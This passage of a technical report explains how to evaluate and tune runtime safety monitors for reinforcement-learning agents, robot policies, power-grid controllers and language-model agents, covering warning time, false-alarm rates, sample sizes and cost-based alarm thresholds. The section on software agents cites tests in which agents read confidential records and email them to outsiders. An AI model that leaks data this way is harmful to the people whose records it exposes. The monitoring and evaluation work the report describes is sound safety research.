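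The difference between 93.5% and 97% probably comes from how the curves treat alarms that later clear. They appear to compare the current score with the threshold at each step, so a safe episode whose score rose above 50% at step 3 and fell back at step 6 would count as correct at step 15. The macro F1 score of 85% that the paper reports for step 15 supports this explanation. Macro F1 combines precision with the share of cases caught, computed separately for safe and unsafe episodes and then averaged. If the monitor had 40 correct alarms, 19 misses and only 11 false alarms at step 15, its accuracy would be 97.0% and its macro F1 score 85.6%, which fits both reported figures. With all 46 false alarms, the macro F1 score would be 76%. A count of 11 would mean that about three quarters of the false alarms had cleared by step 15, but that wouldn't help in operation, because the safety mechanism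 acts the first time the score crosses the threshold.

Step 15 is also late, because the collisions that SMARLA caught happened around step 7 on average. Much of the data the monitor has by step 15 therefore comes from after the typical crash. Accuracy measured a fixed number of steps before the violation is much more informative for an operator than accuracy measured a fixed number of steps after the start.

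### A procedure for one's own agent

The measurement first requires episodes in which the agent runs the same policy it will use in deployment, in a similar mix of situations, with the alarms recorded but disconnected from the safety mechanism. Where a violation would cause real harm, these episodes should take place in a simulator or on a test track.

The operator should use separate episodes to train the monitor, choose the threshold and measure the result. Podolinsky and colleagues split the episodes from familiar tasks into 65% for training, 15% for selecting the best version of the monitor, 10% for setting the threshold and 10% for the final test. They also held back some tasks entirely, to test the monitor on situations that were not in its training data. Zolfagharian and colleagues chose the bucket width that gave the earliest and most accurate predictions in operation, and mention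 no separate episodes for that choice. If they used the test episodes, the reported results are somewhat too favorable.

Next, someone has to mark when each violation happened. This was trivial in SMARLA's tasks because a violation ended the episode, but a robot that fumbles a cup may carry on for a long time afterward. Bhardwaj and colleagues marked the moment of failure by hand. Podolinsky and colleagues gave the videos to Gemini 3.5 Flash, a commercial AI model, and asked for the earliest point at which the mistake becomes apparent or, failing that, when a human operator would take over. This cost about one cent per failed episode. For safety, though, the operator needs to know the last moment when stepping in would still help, which comes before the visible mistake.

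With these marks, the operator needs only one number per episode to test every possible threshold. For a safe episode, it is the highest score at any step, since any threshold at or below it would have caused a false alarm. For an episode with a violation, it is the highest score up to the last useful moment, since any threshold at or below it would have given a timely alarm. For each threshold, the operator then counts how many safe episodes and how many episodes with a violation have a number at or above it.

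Take the imaginary monitor from the first table in this report, with 50 violations and 950 safe episodes, and suppose that its threshold was 30%. Two more thresholds, again with invented counts, might give:

| Threshold | Timely alarms (of 50 violations) | False alarms (of 950 safe episodes) |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 46 (92%) | 238 (25%) |
| 30% | 40 (80%) | 95 (10%) |
| 60% | 28 (56%) | 19 (2%) |

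Plotting the share of timely alarms against the false positive rate for all thresholds gives a curve that shows the trade-off at each step. Raising the threshold from 15% to 30% loses six timely alarms and avoids 143 false ones, or about 24 for each newly missed violation. Raising it from 30% to 60% loses another 12 timely alarms and avoids only 76 false ones, or about six for each newly missed violation.

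The operator can reuse the recorded scores if the equipment changes. Better brakes, for example, make the last useful moment later, so the operator cuts off the scores at the new step and counts again. If a second monitor's curve on the same episodes is higher at every false positive rate, that monitor is better at this deadline, whatever threshold the operator later chooses.

Some operators can't collect violations at all. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, point out that causing failures on purpose can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and they set their thresholds from successful runs alone. Successful runs are enough to control the false positive rate, but they can't be used to measure how many violations the monitor will catch in time. Measuring that side of the trade-off requires failures, either real or simulated.

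### How many episodes it takes

SMARLA's lower-bound rule raised no false alarm in Cart-Pole, in 901 safe episodes. This doesn't mean that the false positive rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no false alarm in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean result is approximately

p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 900 episodes this gives 0.33%. A fleet that completes 10,000 safe episodes a day could have about 33 false alarms a day and still be consistent with the clean test.

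The same calculation applies to misses, with the number of violations in place of the number of safe episodes:

| Trials without an error | Error rate could still be | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | A handful of real-robot runs |
| 59 | 5% | |
| 99 | 3.0% | Violations in Cart-Pole, all caught |
| 132 | 2.2% | Violations in Mountain-Car, all caught |
| 900 | 0.33% | Safe episodes in Cart-Pole, lower-bound rule |
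| 3,000 | 0.1% | |

SMARLA caught 40 of 59 highway collisions, or 68%, and a standard 95% interval for the true share runs from about 55% to 78%. For its 46 false alarms in 941 safe episodes, or 4.9%, the interval runs from 3.7% to 6.5%. The share of violations caught is much less certain than the false positive rate because violations are much rarer than safe episodes. Both intervals assume independent episodes, and a hundred runs from nearly identical starting positions provide less information than a hundred varied ones.

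An operator can run the calculation in reverse to find how many violations a test needs. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 5% of violations, the test needs 59 violations, and the monitor has to catch all of them. If the plan allows one miss, the test needs 93. At the highway agent's collision rate of 5.9%, collecting 59 violations takes about 1,000 episodes. For an agent that has a violation once in 10,000 episodes, it would take 590,000.

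For agents that safe, the operator has to find violations faster, for instance by starting simulated episodes in dangerous situations. Zolfagharian and colleagues suggest taking unsafe episodes from late in the agent's training, when it already behaves much like the finished policy. The operator can use violations from either method to estimate the share caught, as long as they resemble the ones the finished agent will have. The operator still has to measure the false positive rate on ordinary episodes, since dangerous starting positions would cause more false alarms than normal operation.

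A monitor's precision in deployment can't be read off a test set enriched with failures, because precision depends on how often runs fail. Half of the 600 simulated runs that Bhardwaj and colleagues used for testing were failures. Their progress probe caught 64% of failures at a false positive rate of 5%, which gives a precision of 93% when half of the runs fail. If only 5% of runs fail in operation, the same monitor has a precision of 40%. An operator should therefore measure the detection rate and the false positive rate separately, then calculate precision using the deployment's own failure rate.

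Comparing two alarm rules on the same episodes takes fewer episodes than measuring either rule precisely. SMARLA's upper-bound and lower-bound rules differed on eight of 941 safe highway episodes. Only those eight help show which rule has fewer false alarms, because both rules gave the same result on the other 933.

### Single scores for accuracy and earliness

Several papers from 2026 measure the trade-off with a single number. Most of them study robot policies that learned by imitating human demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning, and their monitors predict task failures, which are often harmless. Such a policy usually has no Q-values, so a monitor like SMARLA wouldn't work on it. The scores that particular monitors achieved don't carry over to reinforcement learning agents, but the measures do, because they need only the alarm times, the true outcomes and, in some cases, a marked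 failure time.

Podolinsky and colleagues criticize earlier evaluations for ignoring when the failure happened, and so counting alarms raised after it as successes. They use the early detection rate, the share of failures for which the alarm came at or before the marked failure time. Plotting it against the false positive rate gives a curve like the one above, except that the deadline for the alarm is the failure time instead of the last useful moment. They summarize the curve by the area under it for false positive rates between 0 and 40%, divided by 0.4 so that a perfect monitor scores 100%. They leave out higher rates because a monitor that flags more than 40% of successful runs would be impractical.

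A useless monitor that raised an alarm at the first step of randomly chosen episodes would score 20%, because its early detection rate would always equal its false positive rate. In simulation, when the test required a type of skill missing from the training tasks, Podolinsky and colleagues' monitor scored 39.0%, against 30.1% for the version of SAFE with memory. On a real robot with an unfamiliar task, the two scored 25.8% and 25.1%, not far above chance. On familiar tasks with the same robot, their monitor scored 47.6%.

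The area also averages over many thresholds, but an operator will use only one. An operator who can tolerate false alarms in only 2% of episodes does not benefit from a monitor that performs well only at false positive rates between 20% and 40%. The early detection rate at a 2% false positive rate is a better measure for that operator, if there are enough safe episodes to measure it.

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, instead report time-step-wise accuracy, which gives more credit for a correctly detected failure the earlier the alarm comes. They report it beside balanced accuracy, which ignores timing and averages the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm. A monitor that never raises an alarm has a balanced accuracy of 50%, however rare failures are, so this measure avoids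 the problem with the 97% on the highway. Their monitor averaged 0.72 on balanced accuracy and 0.60 on time-step-wise accuracy, while one of its rivals had 0.62 and 0.58. The lead shrank from ten points to two once timing counted, so balanced accuracy alone would overstate the monitor's advantage for anyone who needs early warning.

The thresholds behind these figures came from 20 successful runs per task in simulation and ten on the real robot. Ten runs without a false alarm are consistent with a false positive rate of up to 26%, so an operator would need many more runs before relying on such a threshold.

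A time-weighted score also fixes the relative weight of accuracy and earliness, and the operator may weigh them very differently. Suppose a measure credits each detected failure with the share of the run remaining at the alarm. One monitor catches eight of ten failures with 25% of the run left, which earns 2.0 points. Another catches four of ten with 60% left and earns 2.4. If the safety mechanism needs only the last 10% of the run to work, it could prevent eight failures with the first monitor but only four with the second, even though the second scores higher.

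## How much warning is enough

To count timely alarms, an operator has to know the last useful moment in each recorded episode. It comes before the violation by the time that the whole response takes:

time needed = monitor delay + decision time + takeover time + time for the safety mechanism + margin

Monitor delay is the time between an observation and the alarm based on it. Test recordings usually don't show this delay, because a step-by-step simulator pauses while the monitor computes. Decision time is how long a person or program takes to choose a response, and takeover time is how long control takes to pass from the agent to the safety mechanism.

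### Braking automatically or handing over to a driver

Suppose a car drives at 25 meters per second (90 km/h) toward a stationary car, and its brakes can take off 6 meters per second every second. It needs 4.2 seconds and 52 meters to stop. Without braking, it would cover those 52 meters in 2.1 seconds and then crash. The brakes therefore have to start 2.1 seconds before the predicted collision, which is half the time they take to stop the car. In general, this part of the sum is

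v / (2a)

where v is the speed at which the gap closes and a is the deceleration.

*ProbGuard* takes about 0.1 seconds per check in a driving simulator. *Pre-VLA* (2026), which checks a robot's planned movements before the robot carries them out, takes 0.18 seconds on average. The interval between checks can matter more than the computation time. *ProbGuard* proposes checking only every 0.5 to 1 seconds to limit the load, so a danger that appears just after one check can't be detected until the next. With a check every 0.5 seconds and 0.1 seconds of computation, the monitor delay can reach 0.6 seconds.

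The other figures in this table are assumptions, which an operator would replace with measurements:

| Part of the response | Automatic braking | Human takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor delay | 0.6 s | 0.6 s |
| Decision time | 0 s | 3.0 s |
| Takeover time | 0 s | 2.0 s |
| Brakes (0.2 s to build up pressure, then 2.1 s) | 2.3 s | 2.3 s |
| Margin | 1.0 s | 3.0 s |
| Time needed | 3.9 s | 10.9 s |

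The one-second margin for automatic braking covers a wet road, where a deceleration of 4 m/s² would raise the braking part of the warning from 2.1 to 3.1 seconds. The human takeover allows two more seconds for a slow driver. With the same car and monitor, the alarm must sound 273 meters before the obstacle if a person takes over, compared with 98 meters if the car brakes automatically.

If the warning time were only the sum of the average times for each part of the response, the response would be late in about half of all cases. Allowing for the worst case in every part gives more warning than necessary, because the parts rarely all run slow together. If decision and takeover times vary independently, each with a roughly normal distribution and a standard deviation of one second, separate 95% margins add up to 3.3 seconds, but a 95% margin for the combined time is only 2.3 seconds. The simplest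 way to find the right warning time is to time the whole response in drills.

The time needed also changes with the situation. At 15 meters per second, braking takes 1.3 seconds instead of 2.1, so the operator should calculate the last useful moment separately for each recorded episode.

### Warning beyond the time needed

If the brakes need 3.9 seconds, an alarm four seconds before a collision prevents it just as well as an alarm ten seconds before. Setting the alarm to sound earlier than necessary causes more false alarms. In the earlier example with 0.1 nats of evidence per step, an operator who gives up 23 surplus steps of warning can cut the false positive rate to a tenth of what it was.

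Surplus warning time has some value if it allows a gentler response. Braking at 2 m/s² instead of 6 m/s² makes the car less likely to be hit from behind, but takes 6.3 seconds instead of 2.1. An operator who wants gentle braking should use 6.3 seconds when calculating how much warning is needed, and set the alarm criterion accordingly.

The driving tests of *ProbGuard* show how expensive surplus warning can get. They used Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules, in seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a breach of traffic law. The monitor's score is the probability of staying safe, so a higher threshold is stricter. The two middle columns use the times from the braking example as a yardstick:

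| Threshold | Average warning, by scenario | At least 3.9 s | At least 10.9 s | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.01 to 15.8 s | 4 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.01 to 23.0 s | 4 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 75% |
| 70% | 0.77 to 38.7 s | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 100% |

Raising the threshold from 30% to 50% lengthened the warning in three scenarios, in one of them from 12.6 to 23.0 seconds. It didn't bring any more scenarios past either yardstick, and it caused false alarms in three quarters of the safe runs. At 70% the monitor flagged every safe run, so its 38.7 seconds of warning contain no information. The safe runs came from only six scenarios, so they are weak evidence for a false positive rate of 0%.

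The highway monitor SMARLA has the opposite problem. Its alarms came with 45% of the episode remaining, but that was only about three steps on average, and Zolfagharian and colleagues report one step in the worst case. The agent there usually closes in on a moving car. If the gap closes at 10 meters per second, the same calculation gives a required warning time of about 2 seconds for automatic braking and 9 for a human takeover. If each step lasts one second, three steps would be enough for automatic braking but one would not, and neither would be enough for a human takeover.

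### A competition with a warning window

Power grid operators have more time to respond to a warning, but they also need more. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports on a competition of the same name, in which about 100 participants entered agents that had to warn a human operator before losing control of a simulated grid. The agents ran part of a standard test grid in five-minute steps by switching lines, rearranging connections inside substations and changing how much the power plants produced. A line that stays overloaded for too long, for example 15 minutes, disconnects itself. Its current then flows through other lines and can overload them too, until part of the grid loses power. An opponent program made such blackouts more likely by disconnecting a line about once a day, for two to eight hours.

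A warning counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout, and 35 minutes was ideal. The organizers reasoned that an operator no longer has time to study the problem in the last ten minutes, and that a warning more than an hour ahead isn't selective enough. The agent also had to name which of three regions was in trouble.

Each alarm used one unit of an attention budget, which represented the operator's limited capacity to respond. The budget could hold at most 3 units and refilled at 1.5 a day, so an agent could send three alarms in a row but then had to wait 16 hours for the next one. No real operator took part, and alarms had no effect on the simulated grid, so they could not prevent a blackout. An agent lost 200 points for a blackout without a valid warning and earned the full 100 for a week without a blackout, however many alarms it had sent, so only the budget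 limited false alarms. Warnings made up 30% of the final score and operating costs the other 70%.

The two best agents, Xd_silly and SupremaciaChina, each kept the grid running in 16 of 24 test weeks:

| | Xd_silly | SupremaciaChina |
|---|---|---|
| Blackouts with a valid warning | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Average attention budget | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |

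The nine valid warnings came 15 to 45 minutes before the blackout. Only one came exactly 35 minutes before and named the right region. In six of the seven other blackouts, the agent's best alarm came ten minutes before the blackout, just too late to count. Marot and colleagues explain that these blackouts often came right after the opponent disconnected a high-voltage line. Before the disconnection, there was little to warn about except that the grid could not survive such a loss.

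In the seventh case the alarm came too early. SupremaciaChina sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout and had no alarm budget left to repeat it. Xd_silly survived the same crisis with four actions and kept the grid running almost to the end of the week. It then gave a valid warning 20 minutes before its blackout. Xd_silly searched up to four actions ahead and raised an alarm only if no sequence of actions relieved the overload. SupremaciaChina raised alarms more readily in response to any overload, so it used up its budget faster.

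Even the winner's alarms were mostly false in the sense that no blackout followed. The winner sent 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 while the grid was running, and only five blackouts had a valid warning. Some of the other alarms may have pointed to real dangers that the agent averted by itself.

Marot and colleagues also tested simple alarm rules on 24 month-long scenarios, all of which ended in a blackout. The first rule raised an alarm whenever one line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave 14 valid warnings for an agent that never acted, but only 10 for an expert agent that simulated many possible actions, because the expert repaired many of the overloads and the alarms raised for them had used up the budget. A second rule also simulated the loss of each line that the opponent might attack, and raised an alarm if this would overload the grid. Valid warnings rose from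 14 to 21 for the passive agent, but only from 10 to 13 for the expert. Both rules used only the state of the grid, which doesn't show which problems the agent will solve.

The competition belonged to a series that the French grid operator RTE started in 2019. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, list two later editions, in 2022 and 2023, on future energy sources and carbon neutrality. The 2022 winner was modelled on AlphaZero, a game-playing program that searches ahead through possible moves. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, improved on this design and tested their version on a small grid with 14 substations. Their best agent lasted 98% of a 28-day run on average, compared with 11% for an agent that did nothing.

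These results measure survival, so they give no warning times. Better control makes warning harder because rarer blackouts lower the precision of alarms. The expert agent's results suggest that the remaining blackouts may also be harder to foresee.

### When early action does harm

By raising an alarm early, SupremaciaChina lost the chance to raise a later one. In other systems, the intervention can spoil a run that was going well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *The Intervention Paradox*, using agents built on language models. They trained a second model to predict failure, and it gave a failing run a higher failure score than a successful one about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to its instructions. On multi-step research questions, undoing actions lowered one agent's success rate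 from 64% to 38%.

The change in the success rate is

p × r − (1 − p) × d

where p is the share of runs that fail without intervention, r is the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d is the share of otherwise successful runs that it disrupts. Intervening helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d). In a trial on simulated household tasks, the researchers estimated r at 12% and d at 56%, so the agent had to fail more than 82% of the time before intervention paid off. It failed 89% of the time, and in the full test the best intervention raised its success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

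Vasudev and colleagues did not compare early with late interventions. Early predictions are less certain, so at the same threshold on a poorly calibrated score, more of the interventions may be made in runs that would have succeeded anyway. Waiting also has a drawback. On the household tasks, a recalibrated version of the predictor intervened less often and helped less, which the researchers attribute to missed chances to rescue runs early.

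Chen (2026), in *AEGIS*, built a robot controller that blocks early interventions. A small model controls a simulated robot arm, with a model about nine times its size as a backup. At every step, a monitor uses the small model's internal activity to estimate the risk that the run will fail. If this estimate passes a threshold, the backup takes over, but never in the first fifth of the task. The number of switches per run is also limited. A takeover can happen only at the end of a block of ten planned movements, which can delay it by up to ten steps, and the backup then keeps control for at least 30 steps.

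Chen ran 700 episodes from the same starting conditions under each arrangement. The small model alone failed in 646 of them and succeeded in 54:

| Arrangement | Failures rescued (of 646) | Successes disrupted (of 54) |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | 65 (10.1%) | 10 |
| Same amount of backup, timed without the monitor | 30 (4.6%) | 17 |
| Switches at random steps | 33 (5.1%) | 10 |

The backup was in control for 38% of the steps under AEGIS. Running the backup from start to finish rescued 32% of the failures, so AEGIS saves computing but succeeds considerably less often. Compared with random switching, the monitor's timing roughly doubled the number of rescues but disrupted just as many successful runs.

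By the formula above, switching in AEGIS has no net effect on the success rate when the small model fails in 65% of runs. The small model failed in 92%, so switching helped. If a more reliable model failed in only half of its runs, and the rates of rescue and disruption stayed the same, switching would lower its success rate. Chen did not test the controller without the block on early switches, so we don't know how much harm the block prevents. The block also rules out any rescue in the first fifth of a task, so it is suitable only where violations can't happen that early.

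### Agents that work through software

A language-model agent receives its task in words and carries it out by calling tools, for example to read a file or send an email. It usually has no Q-values to monitor. Its runs are also short, averaging eight steps in *SafetyDrift*, compared with up to 200 in Cart-Pole and 2,016 in a week on the simulated grid.

Software can usually wait for its monitor, while a car keeps moving, and this is the most important difference for lead time. An email, for example, stays unsent until the system releases it. The monitor in *SafetyDrift* checks each action before the agent carries it out, so an alarm on the violating action can still prevent the harm. A slow monitor then delays the task without using up warning time. This no longer holds once the agent starts a process that continues without it. In one *ProbGuard* example, a household agent must not leave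 the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

*SafetyDrift* tested its monitor on office and programming tasks in which an agent might, for instance, read confidential records and then email them to an outsider. In 72 test runs, the monitor caught 36 of 38 violations, on average 3.7 steps ahead, and raised false alarms in 4 of 34 safe runs (12%, with a 95% interval of 5% to 27%). Blocking an email requires no advance warning, so an operator could give up most of the 3.7 steps if waiting would reduce false alarms.

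The type of task may explain much of this result. Across all 357 recorded runs, every communication task and 80% of the data-handling tasks ended in a violation, compared with 3% to 4% of the system administration and debugging tasks. A rule that flagged all communication and data-handling tasks before the first step would have caught 97% of the violations with a false positive rate of 12%, about the same as the monitor. A better test would measure how well the monitor separates safe runs from unsafe ones within a single type of task.

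For language-model agents doing household tasks, *ProbGuard* reports how often runs were unsafe and how often the agent completed the task, but not how early the warnings came. Without a monitor, the agent behaved unsafely in 41% of runs and completed the task in 59%. When the monitor stopped every run whose estimated probability of staying safe fell below 90%, unsafe runs fell to 3% and completed tasks to 10%. With a threshold of 50%, 21% of runs were unsafe and 41% of tasks were completed.

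## How to set the alarm threshold from the costs of error

In the household results of *ProbGuard*, stopping every run whose estimated risk of becoming unsafe exceeded 50% cut unsafe runs by 20 percentage points and completed tasks by 18, compared with no monitor. Lowering the threshold to 10% cut unsafe runs by another 18 points and completed tasks by another 31. The lower threshold is therefore worth using only if an unsafe run does more harm than about 1.7 unfinished tasks (31/18). That is surely true for a robot that may leave a stove burning, but it may not be for one that may chip a plate.

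### A single now-or-never choice

The simplest case is an alarm that the monitor must raise now or not at all. Let p be the probability that a violation follows if nobody intervenes. A false stop costs C, a violation costs L, and stopping now averts a share r of that harm. The share can be less than 1 because late braking may only soften a collision. This gives four possible costs:

| | A violation would have followed | The run would have ended safely |
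|---|---|---|
| Stop | (1 − r)L | C |
| Carry on | L | 0 |

On average, stopping costs p(1 − r)L + (1 − p)C and carrying on costs pL. Stopping is cheaper if the harm it can be expected to avert, prL, is greater than the expected cost of a false stop, (1 − p)C. Solving for p gives the rule: raise the alarm when

p > C / (C + rL)

Only the ratio of the costs matters, so the operator can set C, the cost of a false stop, to 1 and express the cost of a violation as a multiple of it. Suppose stopping averts 90% of the harm. If a violation is three times as bad as a false stop, the threshold is 1/3.7, or 27%. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is 1/901, or about 0.11%.

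The table assumes that a justified stop costs nothing beyond the harm it fails to avert. If every stop costs C, justified or not, the threshold becomes C/(rL). The first threshold in the table then rises from 27% to 37%, and the second stays at about 0.11%.

The formula can also be used in reverse to find the ratio of harms that a threshold implies. A threshold θ is right only if the harm averted is (1 − θ)/θ times as bad as a false stop, so a 50% threshold implies that the two are equally bad. Zolfagharian and colleagues used 50% for SMARLA, the highway monitor, because they judged it the best trade-off between early and accurate predictions. They preferred the upper-bound rule to err on the side of caution, but with 100 voting trees that rule amounts to a threshold of 40%, which is right if the averted harm is 1.5 times as bad as a false stop. The lowest threshold they tried, 25%, implies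 a ratio of only three.

Sometimes a false stop can cause the same kind of harm as a violation. Suppose that one in 200 false stops on a highway leads to a rear-end collision as bad as the one the monitor predicted. A false stop then costs at least L/200. With r at 0.9, the threshold should never be below 1/181, or 0.55%. L cancels out, so nobody has to estimate how bad a collision is to calculate this minimum. The break-even rule of Vasudev and colleagues for language-model agents, p > d/(r + d), applies to another such case, in which a disrupted success and an unrescued failure each mean one fewer completed task.

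### Measuring what a stop averts

The share r depends on the response as well as on the danger. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured something close to r for two robot-arm policies in simulation. They saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy every eight or ten steps. They then returned to the saved states of failed runs and tried two responses from each, usually four times and up to 16 times in borderline cases. One response let the policy continue with small random disturbances to its movements. The other was a scripted recovery: the arm froze, released any object it was gripping and drew back before the policy resumed.

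For one policy, 14 of 66 failed runs contained a state from which carrying on would succeed at least half the time, by a cautious estimate. The scripted recovery raised that count to 33. But when the researchers weakened the same policy by adding noise to its movements, the recovery lowered the count from 50 of 51 failed runs to 43.

The recovery script's chance of success didn't always shrink with time either. It rose again later in eight of the 20 failed runs that the researchers re-examined with 32 attempts per state. An operator should therefore measure r at several moments before the violation instead of assuming that it declines steadily.

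### The value of waiting

The now-or-never formula leaves out the option of looking again at the next step. Return to the invented highway case in which a slower car ahead leaves the lane seven times out of ten and the agent hits it the other three. Let a collision cost three false stops. Stopping now averts 90% of the harm. Stopping one step later, when the other driver's intention is clear, averts 60%. The risk of 30% is above the 27% threshold, so by the formula the agent should stop now. The expected costs, in false stops, are:

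| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 3 | 0.79 |
| Carry on regardless | 0.3 × 3 | 0.90 |
| Wait one step, then stop only if the car is still there | 0.3 × 0.4 × 3 | 0.36 |

Waiting costs less than half as much as stopping now. It avoids every false stop and gives up only the difference between averting 90% and averting 60% of the harm. If the next step will settle the question, the threshold for stopping now is therefore

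C / (C + (r now − r next)L)

which is 53% here. If a collision cost 20 false stops, this threshold would be 14%, and stopping now would be right. If the next observation tells the monitor only part of what it needs, the correct threshold lies between the now-or-never value and this one. And if waiting loses nothing, because the last useful moment is still some way off, the threshold is 100% and the monitor should always wait.

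When many steps remain, the comparison has to cover all of them. Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2020) give a method for this in *Early Classification of Time Series Cost-based Optimization Criterion and Algorithms*. The user supplies the cost of each kind of wrong classification and a cost of delay that grows with time, both in the same unit, such as dollars. At every step, the program adds the expected cost of an error to the cost of the delay so far, then estimates the same sum for every later step. If the present step has the lowest total, the program decides. Otherwise it takes another measurement and repeats the comparison.

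The method, called Economy, bases its estimates for later steps on complete series in the training data. The version that did best groups these series by the classifier's confidence at each step. It can then look up how series like the current one usually continued and how often the classifier was still wrong about them later.

The benchmark by Renault and colleagues compared Economy with simpler rules, all using the same classifier. In the first setting, every error cost the same and the cost of delay grew linearly. On 77 datasets, a plain confidence threshold, which decides as soon as one class reaches a set probability, was among the four best rules, as was Economy. Renault and colleagues had tuned the threshold on training data to minimize total cost, so it did take costs into account indirectly. Two rules that used no cost information decided about halfway through the series whatever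 the costs were, and did clearly worse.

The second setting was closer to safety monitoring. A missed anomaly cost 100 times as much as a false alarm, and the cost of delay rose exponentially. Economy did best overall on 34 datasets. Stopping Rule, which combines confidence with elapsed time and uses costs only in training, was close behind. The plain threshold dropped out of the top group. It still did fairly well because the cost of delay climbed steeply only after about 60% of the series, and by then the classifier was usually confident enough to decide.

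In *Alert*, Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train the rule that chooses between waiting and deciding. On 30 datasets with similarly lopsided costs, this rule had the best average rank. It generally decided later than its rivals, but the reduction in error costs usually outweighed the added cost of delay. When error costs were equal and the cost of delay was linear, the rules did not differ significantly. A rule that weighs costs at every step therefore seems to help mainly when one error is much worse than the other, which is the usual situation in safety.

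These results apply only partly to safety monitors. The benchmark penalizes delay equally in every series, whereas for a safety monitor, waiting does harm only in dangerous episodes, and the monitor never has to declare a run safe. The rules also control only when to output the classifier's answer, which is whichever class is more likely. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a 10% risk is well above the now-or-never threshold of about 1%, but the classifier would still label the series normal. For a safety monitor, the costs of error should determine how much risk warrants an alarm as well as when to raise it.

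Some machines run without a natural end, so there is no complete series to classify. In *When to Classify Events in Open Times Series?*, Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2022) apply the same cost comparison to these machines, using a window of recent measurements that moves toward a given future moment. They set a maximum time before that moment, beyond which no warning signs exist yet, and a minimum, below which detecting the event is no longer useful.

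### Three alarm rules compared

An operator can also compare whole alarm rules by counting their errors. This doesn't require a score that is a true probability. Imagine three rules for the same monitor and 10,000 episodes, of which 100 would end in a violation if nobody intervened. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Rule | False positive rate | False stops | Violations prevented | Violations remaining |
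|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5% | 495 | 95 | 5 |
| Middle | 1% | 99 | 85 | 15 |
| Late | 0.1% | 10 | 60 | 40 |

If justified stops cost nothing and a violation costs L false stops, the early rule costs 495 + 5L in total. The middle rule costs 99 + 15L and the late rule 9.9 + 40L:

| Cost of one violation, in false stops | Early | Middle | Late | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 505 | 129 | 90 | Late |
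| 10 | 545 | 249 | 410 | Middle |
| 100 | 995 | 1,599 | 4,010 | Early |

Moving from the late rule to the middle rule adds 89 false stops and prevents 25 more violations, or about 3.6 false stops for each violation prevented. Moving from the middle rule to the early rule adds another 396 false stops and prevents only ten more violations, or about 40 for each. The best choice therefore depends on how many false stops would do as much harm as one violation. If the number is below about 0.17, having no monitor is best. The late rule is best from there up to about 3.6, the middle rule from 3.6 up to about 40, and the early rule above that.

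Including the cost of justified stops hardly changes this. If a justified stop costs as much as a false one, both switching points rise by exactly one, to about 4.6 and 41.

The operator can do the same division with measured counts. For the imaginary monitor with thresholds of 15%, 30% and 60%, lowering the threshold from 60% to 30% caused about six extra false alarms for each additional violation caught in time, and then lowering it to 15% caused about 24. If a violation does as much harm as ten false stops and a timely alarm prevents it completely, 30% is the best of the three thresholds.

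### When violations are rare

If the same three rules are applied to a much safer agent, with one violation in 10,000 episodes instead of one in 100, the number of false stops stays almost the same, but there is far less harm to prevent. The late rule is now best until a violation is as bad as about 360 false stops, and the early rule is best only when a violation is worse than about 4,000.

In both deployments, the best rule depends on the expected harm per episode without a monitor, which is the base rate of violations multiplied by the harm of each one, measured in false stops. The middle rule becomes better than the late one when this product reaches about 0.036 false stops per episode, and the early rule becomes the best at about 0.4. The same rule is therefore best for a violation that happens once in 100 episodes and is as harmful as 40 false stops as for one that happens once in 10,000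 episodes and is as harmful as 4,000.

Precision falls as collisions become rarer. In the highway test, SMARLA caught 68% of the collisions, and 47% of its alarms were correct. Zolfagharian and colleagues give its false positive rate as 4.8%. If one episode in 10,000 ended in a collision, a million episodes would contain 100 collisions. At the same rates, the monitor would catch 68 of them and raise about 48,000 false alarms. Its precision would be about 0.14%, or one correct alarm in roughly 700.

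Even at such low precision, acting on the monitor's alarms is worthwhile if the harm averted outweighs about 700 false stops. This might be true of an inspection robot that only has to pause for a second. It can't be true of the car above, where one false stop in 200 causes a collision, because the harm averted is equivalent to at most 180 false stops.

The score also needs correcting when the base rate changes. SMARLA's training data contained 222 unsafe episodes and 3,778 safe ones, so the odds of a collision were about 1 to 17. If only one episode in 10,000 is unsafe, the odds are about 590 times lower. Dividing the odds implied by each score by this factor corrects the score, provided that collisions have become rarer but unsafe and safe episodes still look the same. A score of 50% then means a risk of about 0.17%, so an operator who keeps the alarm at an uncorrected 50% stops the car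 at that much lower risk.

For a monitor to be better than no monitor, its false positive rate has to stay below

b/(1 − b) × D × rL/C

where b is the base rate and D the share of violations that it detects. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues derived a formula of this type for robot arms, where an alarm ends the attempt and the robot starts again. They set the cost of a reset to 1 and the cost of the time for a typical successful run to 0.1. One of their monitors raises the alarm when the arm has gone too long without moving more than a centimeter between checks. It detected 88% of failures, on average at step 133. A failing run would otherwise have continued to the time limit at step 220, so each correct alarm saved 87 steps, worth about 0.09 resets. A false alarm cost about 1.24 resets, because the robot had to start over.

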